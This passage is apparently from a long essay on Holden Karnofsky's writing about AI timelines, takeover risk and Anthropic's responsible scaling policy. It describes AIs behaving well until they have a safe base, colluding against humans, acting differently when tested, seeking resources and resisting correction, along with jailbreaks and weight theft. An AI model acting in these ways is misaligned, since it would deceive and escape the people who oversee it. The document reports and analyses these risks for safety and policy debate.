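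Karnofsky later published two posts on the weak points of the series. He thought the weakest was that its argument needed full automation. If AI could do 99% of the work, the remaining 1% might delay everything else, for instance if experiments take time or need regulators' approval. He accepted this, but replied that AI would need to automate only a few activities, such as making better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. He admitted that he had not shown in detail how AI could do even these without delays.

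The other weak point was lock-in. The blog Overcoming Bias had objected that rival societies would keep attacking each other and so keep changing. Karnofsky replied that they might divide the galaxy by agreement, or that settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. He also thought most of his argument held without lock-in, because humans would still lose their place as the main force in events.

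In *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century*, a critic on the EA Forum complained that the series lacked rigour and that its claims were vague and seemed to shift. The criticism is fair about lock-in, for which Karnofsky relied on a physicist's informal notes, but less fair about the date of PASTA, for which he gave probabilities and a method.

### Biological anchors

The method came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. She asked when somebody would be able to afford to train an AI as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do. Karnofsky summarised her approach in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). In outline, it works like this:

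1. Estimate the size of the brain. It has about 100 trillion synapses, and Cotra counted each as one parameter, an adjustable number in a neural network. She then multiplied by ten in case artificial networks are less efficient. GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, had 175 billion parameters.
2. Estimate the computing power needed to train a network of that size. This depends on how many attempts it needs and how long each attempt lasts. A million attempts at a one-second task are much cheaper than a million attempts at a month-long project.
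3. Project how quickly computing will get cheaper, how much algorithms will improve, and how much AI companies will be able to spend. In 2021 the most demanding training would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.
4. Find the year in which the budget covers the cost. Repeating this with many different assumptions gives a probability for each year.

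Reviewers disagreed most about the length of the attempts. A long task may consist of short ones, as when a model writes an essay by repeatedly adding a good next sentence. If so, training would take much less computation. Cotra also included an extreme case in which training takes as much computation as all the animals in history performed, and it still gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

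Karnofsky summarized Cotra's overall forecast as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. His own was slightly more cautious. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he explained which other estimates he would find reasonable.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | more than 10% | 10% to 50% |
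| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

Karnofsky wrote that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a 60 to 65% probability, but lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. He used Cotra's model to judge when computing power would be so plentiful that other obstacles would probably be overcome, though he did not expect anybody to build AI the way the model described.

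### Yudkowsky's objection and what happened next

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he wrote as a series of imaginary conversations. He argued that predicting AGI from the brain's computation is as useless as predicting that it will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, roughly the power the brain runs on, because brains and AIs use computation in completely different ways. He also argued that the computation an AGI needs depends on how much its builders understand about intelligence, which chip prices don't measure. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did with its median of 2050.

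He gave few dates of his own, though the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that he had once, not entirely seriously, offered even odds on 2030.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had explicitly allowed for other routes to AI. He argued that if one expensive route becomes affordable in a certain year, somebody may already have found a cheaper one, so Cotra's estimate works as a "soft upper bound" on the date. He also defended Moravec's forecast of 2010, arguing that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, that forecast was much better than most people's feeling in 1988 that it was nowhere close. He acknowledged that Cotra's report gave people who expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

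Yudkowsky replied that the soft upper bound assumes the expensive route works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at roughly the level expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to existing methods would probably work, given enough computing and a few more decades of innovation. This was their underlying disagreement, and later evidence favours Karnofsky. Alexander found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that progress had mostly kept following computing power and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning.

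But the forecast was still much too slow. According to Alexander, Cotra had expected the effective computing power available for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms improved. Relying mainly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, she had assumed that they became about 30% more efficient each year, while the real figure was about 200%. When John Crox put newer data into an updated version of the model, the estimated date moved to 2030. Yudkowsky was therefore probably right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, though his reason for expecting it has so far turned out to be wrong.

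Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, support the same conclusion. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Alexander wrote in 2026 that AI could already do most tasks that take humans seconds, was progressing through those that take hours and would soon reach those that take a day. He also cited a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that serious self-improvement by AI would require a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months. However, METR's figures don't perfectly reflect performance in real life, and PASTA would also have to deal with laboratories and factories, where the last 1% of the work may be hardest to automate. Karnofsky had also warned in *Are we “trending toward” transformative AI?* (2021) that trends in how capable AI seems are unreliable. His estimate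 of a "more than 10%" chance of transformative AI by 2036 remains defensible, but his lack of sympathy for anybody who put the chance above 50% now looks like a mistake.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky turned from when such AI might arrive to whether it could defeat humanity, leaving aside why it would attack. He argued that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough because there could be so many of them, whereas Bostrom had imagined a machine vastly more intelligent than any human.

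He worked out the number from Cotra's framework. Suppose training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations, and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. They could also run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

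The result depends on how much more computation training takes than running. If training took a hundredth of the computation and running took the same amount as before, the starting population would be about three million. That would reduce the early danger, but it would not prevent the growth that Karnofsky expected to follow.

Humans could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thought the AIs might behave well until they had a safe place to operate from. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or exploit security flaws so that a company believed its AIs were working normally. He did not think a balance of power between companies or countries would help if the AIs on every side cooperated against humans. He expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from obedience to fighting very quickly. These scenarios are speculative,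 and they assume that the AIs share a goal and can coordinate in secret. Karnofsky's point was that before anybody builds a technology able to overpower humanity, there should be a strong argument that it is safe.

### Why AIs might deceive people

Karnofsky had already suggested in 2021 that trial-and-error training could give AI systems aims their developers didn't intend, because it strengthens whatever produces good results. Suppose a system gets a good score whenever its work gives it control of more electric power, because technological progress often has that effect. It might come to pursue electricity for its own sake, and nobody would notice until it was powerful. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but many people care more about status or enjoyment.

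Human judges can also encourage deception by accident. In a guest post for the series, Cotra compared developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. A candidate who wants to help, one who only wants approval, and one who is secretly plotting may all do equally well in the interview.

Karnofsky developed this problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (December 2022), which describes four difficulties. Training an AI not to deceive people may teach it only to avoid getting caught, much as the cyclist Lance Armstrong appeared clean for years because he hid his doping well. Developers can observe AIs only while humans are in control, and King Lear similarly could not tell how his daughters would treat him once they had his power. AIs too weak to manipulate anybody are poor subjects for research on manipulation, just as lab mice may teach researchers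 little about humans. Finally, meeting AIs far more capable than humans would be like first contact with extraterrestrials, because nobody has experience with either.

A week later, in *High-Level Hopes for AI Alignment*, he described three ways to avoid an AI takeover. Researchers might learn to read a network's internal workings, which he called digital neuroscience. Developers might build limited AIs, with aims so narrow or short-term that taking over the world wouldn't help achieve them. Or they might use some AIs to check others. Limited AI has some of the appeal of the tool AI he favored in 2012, and the same main weakness, which is that competitors can still build something more ambitious. Using AIs to check others depends on the supervising AIs not colluding with the ones they supervise.

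A later experiment supports his concern about measurement. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. In tests, the rate of such actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, as in the Armstrong problem. The study also makes the lab mice comparison less discouraging, because researchers now have models capable enough to show the behaviour they want to prevent, though it is not evidence that these models wanted to take over.

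### Success without dignity

In August 2022 Karnofsky introduced "nearcasting", or asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. This let him discuss familiar training methods and realistic choices for an imaginary AI company he named Magma. It also led to his later proposals for companies and governments. He concluded that the risk from misaligned AI was serious but not inevitable.

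Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic. He wrote in his April 2022 post "Death With Dignity" that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. His despair was real, though he published the post around April Fools' Day. He urged people to keep improving the odds of survival, however slightly, and to think of each improvement as dying with more dignity.

Karnofsky answered in March 2023 with *Success Without Dignity*, arguing that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem barely grew and made no surprising discoveries. He thought the first AIs able to do useful alignment research might be roughly as capable as humans, and that fairly basic precautions might be enough to keep them safe. The ability to copy AIs in huge numbers, which made a takeover possible, would then also let people use them to work out how to control more powerful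 systems. He did not mean to reassure anybody, because he thought extra effort was most valuable when success and failure were both plausible.

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, disputed the step on which this plan depends, and Karnofsky published an account of their discussion the same month. Soares thought that training an AI to make important progress in alignment research would, by default, almost certainly make it dangerous. To do such work, the AI would have to become good at pursuing difficult goals, and it would learn that gaining resources and avoiding correction help with nearly any goal. He thought it would not absorb its safety training deeply enough to keep it from becoming dangerous. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen but thought it much less likely, at least with some training methods. They could not settle the disagreement by experiment in 2023 because no AI could yet do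 such research.

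## Information security, company commitments and Anthropic's scaling policy, 2022 to 2026

Karnofsky's hope of avoiding an AI takeover depended on how AI companies behaved as well as on technical research. In late 2022 he described what he called the deployment problem. A company close to building extremely powerful AI may cause a catastrophe if it rushes ahead, but if it holds back, a less careful competitor may get there first. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he worried that some of the many groups building AI would skip the extra work.

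Karnofsky wanted careful companies to research alignment, show others how dangerous AI could be, and keep their most sensitive information secret. Two companies that both wanted to slow down could make a deal or even merge. Governments could watch for dangerous projects and stop them in an emergency. But he also wanted careful companies to deploy powerful AI quickly once they were confident it was safe, because that AI could help contain the dangerous systems that others built.

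This advice combines two frames that Karnofsky had described in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). In the "caution" frame, the main danger is haste, so countries and companies should build trust and slow down. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who develops transformative AI first, so people should help the right country or company win. He took both seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal disaster, people are too confident about who the good guys are, and helping one side win is often lucrative. This warning also applies to his own later position at Anthropic.

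### Four ways to reduce the risk

In June 2023 Karnofsky set out his strategy in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He avoided the word "plan" because it suggested that humanity would fail unless several unlikely things all went right. He recommended four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He thought each could help even if the other three went badly.

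He considered the careful company the riskiest of the four. It could pay for alignment research, develop practices that others copied, and use a lead of several months to put its AIs to work on safety. However, its leaders could always argue that they had to move fast now to stay relevant and do good later, and he saw no foolproof way to tell whether they deserved trust. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

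Karnofsky thought such a company need not speed up AI much, provided it released nothing more advanced than its competitors already had. Two years later, in the July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (80,000 Hours), he wanted Anthropic to be on the frontier and to "care a lot about winning the race". It is hard to see how a company could do that and still meet his earlier condition.

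Karnofsky ranked information security so high because a thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that an expensive training process produces. The thief could then run the model without paying to train it, and could also remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. A single theft could therefore wipe out a careful company's lead and give the model to somebody reckless. He doubted that ordinary commercial security would stop a government's hackers.

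Karnofsky thought security could help without being perfect. If stealing a model took months, a careful company could use that time for safety research, and the thief might still have to rebuild much of the software around the model. He thought a few very good security specialists could make a large difference, and that people worried about existential risk were neglecting the problem.

### Standards and the question of a pause

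As an example of a standard, Karnofsky imagined a rule about AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. If a model seemed capable of this, its developer would not deploy it or train a much larger one without strong assurances about security and alignment. A few leading companies would adopt the rule voluntarily, and others would find it embarrassing to refuse. Governments could later hire the people who had worked on the standard and turn it into law. He admitted that companies could game a vague rule, but thought it would still make them more careful.

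He took leave from Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work directly on AI risk, and developed this idea with the model testers at METR. They called the result a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

That October, in *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky answered people who had asked whether he would rather stop AI development altogether. If everybody shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI systems more capable and on building more of the chips used to train them. The pause could last for decades. He put the risk of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%. If it came soon on the current path, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90%. In 2016 he had not thought catastrophic accidents likely overall.

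He was less sure about a partial pause. If a ban covered large training runs but left companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips, progress might be extremely fast once the ban ended. He thought an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first, but that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it.

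RSPs appealed to Karnofsky as a compromise, because someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can still agree that a company should stop if its model turns out to be dangerous. He hoped to build wide agreement that "pausing under certain conditions would be good", and he expected this to make regulation easier. He also wrote that RSPs were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than the rules companies set for themselves.

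### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2024, and that September he explained the method in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if necessary. His main example was an AI that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

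The trigger, which he called a tripwire, is the ability to guide a malicious person to a substantial chance (he suggested more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He had in mind someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

Testing for this directly would mean asking people to build the weapon, so evaluators need substitutes. They could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, and compare those who have the AI's help with those who don't. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI, and use the conversations to write quicker tests. The easiest method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may still be unable to guide somebody through the real work. To be safe, the developer should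 act when the tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

Once that happens, the developer needs two protections. It must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and check this with a "red team" that tries to get it. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Until it can do both, it should not deploy or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

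Karnofsky recognised that a company might stop while a reckless competitor carried on. He therefore suggested an escape clause, under which a company "may cease adhering to these commitments" if somebody who isn't following them is close to building more capable models. This makes the commitments less risky for a company to make, but also weakest when competition is strongest. He thought voluntary commitments would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and hoped regulators could begin using tested versions of them in about two years.

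He published two more papers at Carnegie that December. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed six possible tripwires. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* argued that companies should release early versions of their safety policies and improve them later, as they do with products. He soon had a chance to apply this advice to Anthropic's policy.

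### Rewriting Anthropic's policy

Karnofsky advised Anthropic for some months before joining it full-time in January 2025. His main job was the RSP, and that February he began arguing for a thorough revision of it. Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The same day, writing in a personal capacity, he explained his reasons for supporting the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

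Earlier versions were built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. Karnofsky said he had wanted RSPs to push companies to work urgently on protections, try out practices that could later become law, and build agreement about the risks. He had never relied on companies pausing voluntarily.

He thought the first goal had been partly met. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to stop users from "jailbreaking" its models, or tricking them into breaking their rules, to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers developed classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Teams across the company then had to run them cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and agree on exemptions. Karnofsky believed this would not have happened without something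 like the RSP, though he was unsure it had been worth the effort. A critic commenting on LessWrong guessed that anybody could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. The critic had spent only about five hours on the question, so this is weak evidence against the classifiers. But Karnofsky's account mainly shows that the policy changed the company's priorities, and gives much less evidence of how far it reduced the danger.

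His view of weight security had changed more. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a large file of weights unnoticed. He considered the limits a reasonable bet but worried that the focus on weights had drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would protect the company against all kinds of attack. He still thought weight security was extremely important, but had a better sense of how hard it was to stop the strongest attackers. He had also told 80,000 Hours that a lone terrorist was unlikely to steal a model's weights and run it, because anyone with the resources to do so would probably have an easier way to get a weapon. Less than a year earlier, he had made protection against this kind of theft half of his main example at Carnegie.

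The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were much harder to meet. People generally understood them to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic (2026) cited an assessment by the research organisation RAND that meeting RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible".

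Karnofsky wrote that when he first promoted RSPs, he already thought it unachievable to secure model weights against governments if transformative AI came very soon. He still wanted companies to agree that this level of security was desirable, start working towards it, and "figure something out" if time ran short. That may have been a sensible way to set goals, but it was a poor basis for what many people took to be a promise.

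### The grey zone

Karnofsky's best argument for the change is that the evidence of risk has been ambiguous. When he and METR designed RSPs, he imagined that a model would cross a recognisable line and that its developer could then warn the world. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after much research, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this situation a "grey zone" and expected companies to stay in it for a long time. If Anthropic paused there, he thought, governments would see it as crying wolf, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

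The old policy also made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic's staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause or slow down, which would hurt it badly and, Karnofsky believed, do little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that protections were on track, but he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

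The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause by one company would persuade anybody else, but it does not make continuing any safer. A company in the grey zone can't show that its models are safe, and many people had wanted a commitment to stop in that situation.

Version 3.0 separates three functions that the old policy combined. A list of recommendations describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing the danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals that the company considers ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them.

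Anthropic also dropped its implied commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not keep the risk acceptably low. Karnofsky called this the biggest change in the new version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, which Open Philanthropy had funded, compares the versions.

| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections are not ready in time | Pause, with an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
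| A model could help make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Governments may try to steal the weights | Stronger security required at a later level | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| AI could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No commitment to write one at this level |

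Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, and that it now promised a serious effort to match competitors' better protections where the cost was similar. They disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. However, they thought the new version made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

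### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

The critic who doubted the classifiers also wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had argued in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining what the conditions were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. The critic answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the conditions whenever it likes. A second critic wrote that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had based career decisions on.

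Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he could not recall hearing such promises himself and had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. He regarded the first RSP as a first draft and was frustrated that people treated any loosening of it as dishonourable.

Another reader pointed out that Karnofsky's Carnegie paper included delay in its definition of an if-then commitment. He correctly replied that the paper also contained the escape clause, and that his earlier writing had relied on regulation to bring about a pause. But he had also written in the paper that Anthropic's policy committed it to pause as needed. Anthropic had called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections. According to Williams and Freund, the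 first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. People who read the 2023 policy as a nearly unconditional promise were therefore right, even if Karnofsky had never wanted one.

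The new policy also lets a company do very little, because it requires a Roadmap and Risk Reports but, as Karnofsky acknowledged, can't ensure that either is good. He hoped that outsiders would compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with the worst ones. He also wrote that RSPs work mostly through employees who take them seriously, so they may achieve least at the companies that worry him most. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it must accept outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances. They suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. Karnofsky said that outside review was still experimental and that suitable reviewers were hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have so many ties to the safety organisations that might do the work.

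Much of the dispute depends on what other companies would do. In 2022 Karnofsky worried that two companies might both want to slow down but be afraid of each other. By 2025 he thought this was a poor description of the real race. He told 80,000 Hours that many developers did not believe in the risks, or did not care, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He did not name them, so the claim is difficult to check. He also said his decision to pause would not depend on a capability threshold. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether a pause was likely to change what governments and other companies did.

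Some critics replied that Anthropic's leaders treat political support for a pause as beyond their control, when they could help build it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund thought that if no company can act safely alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky agreed that companies could not keep the risk low without government, but in the 2025 interview he mostly declined to judge Anthropic's lobbying, which he left to its policy team.

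Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Anthropic's changes may affect other companies, many of which modelled their policies on the RSP. Williams and Freund worried that some would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. Karnofsky hoped that others would adopt similar policies. He thought little would be lost if they stopped promising to pause, because he did not believe that any leading company would slow down much on its own.

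Karnofsky's marriage gives him a financial interest in the change he led, which spares his wife's company, Anthropic, a potentially very expensive pause. When he defended RSPs in 2023, a reader asked whether his financial interest explained why he preferred them to an immediate pause. The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said he did not care about money but did not expect people to believe him, and that they should judge his arguments instead of trusting him.

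People can do that more easily with his public argument about competitors and the grey zone than with his account of events inside Anthropic, including his judgement that its staff made no unreasonable calls under pressure. Wiblin similarly said that outsiders often lack the information needed to decide whether a company has acted reasonably.
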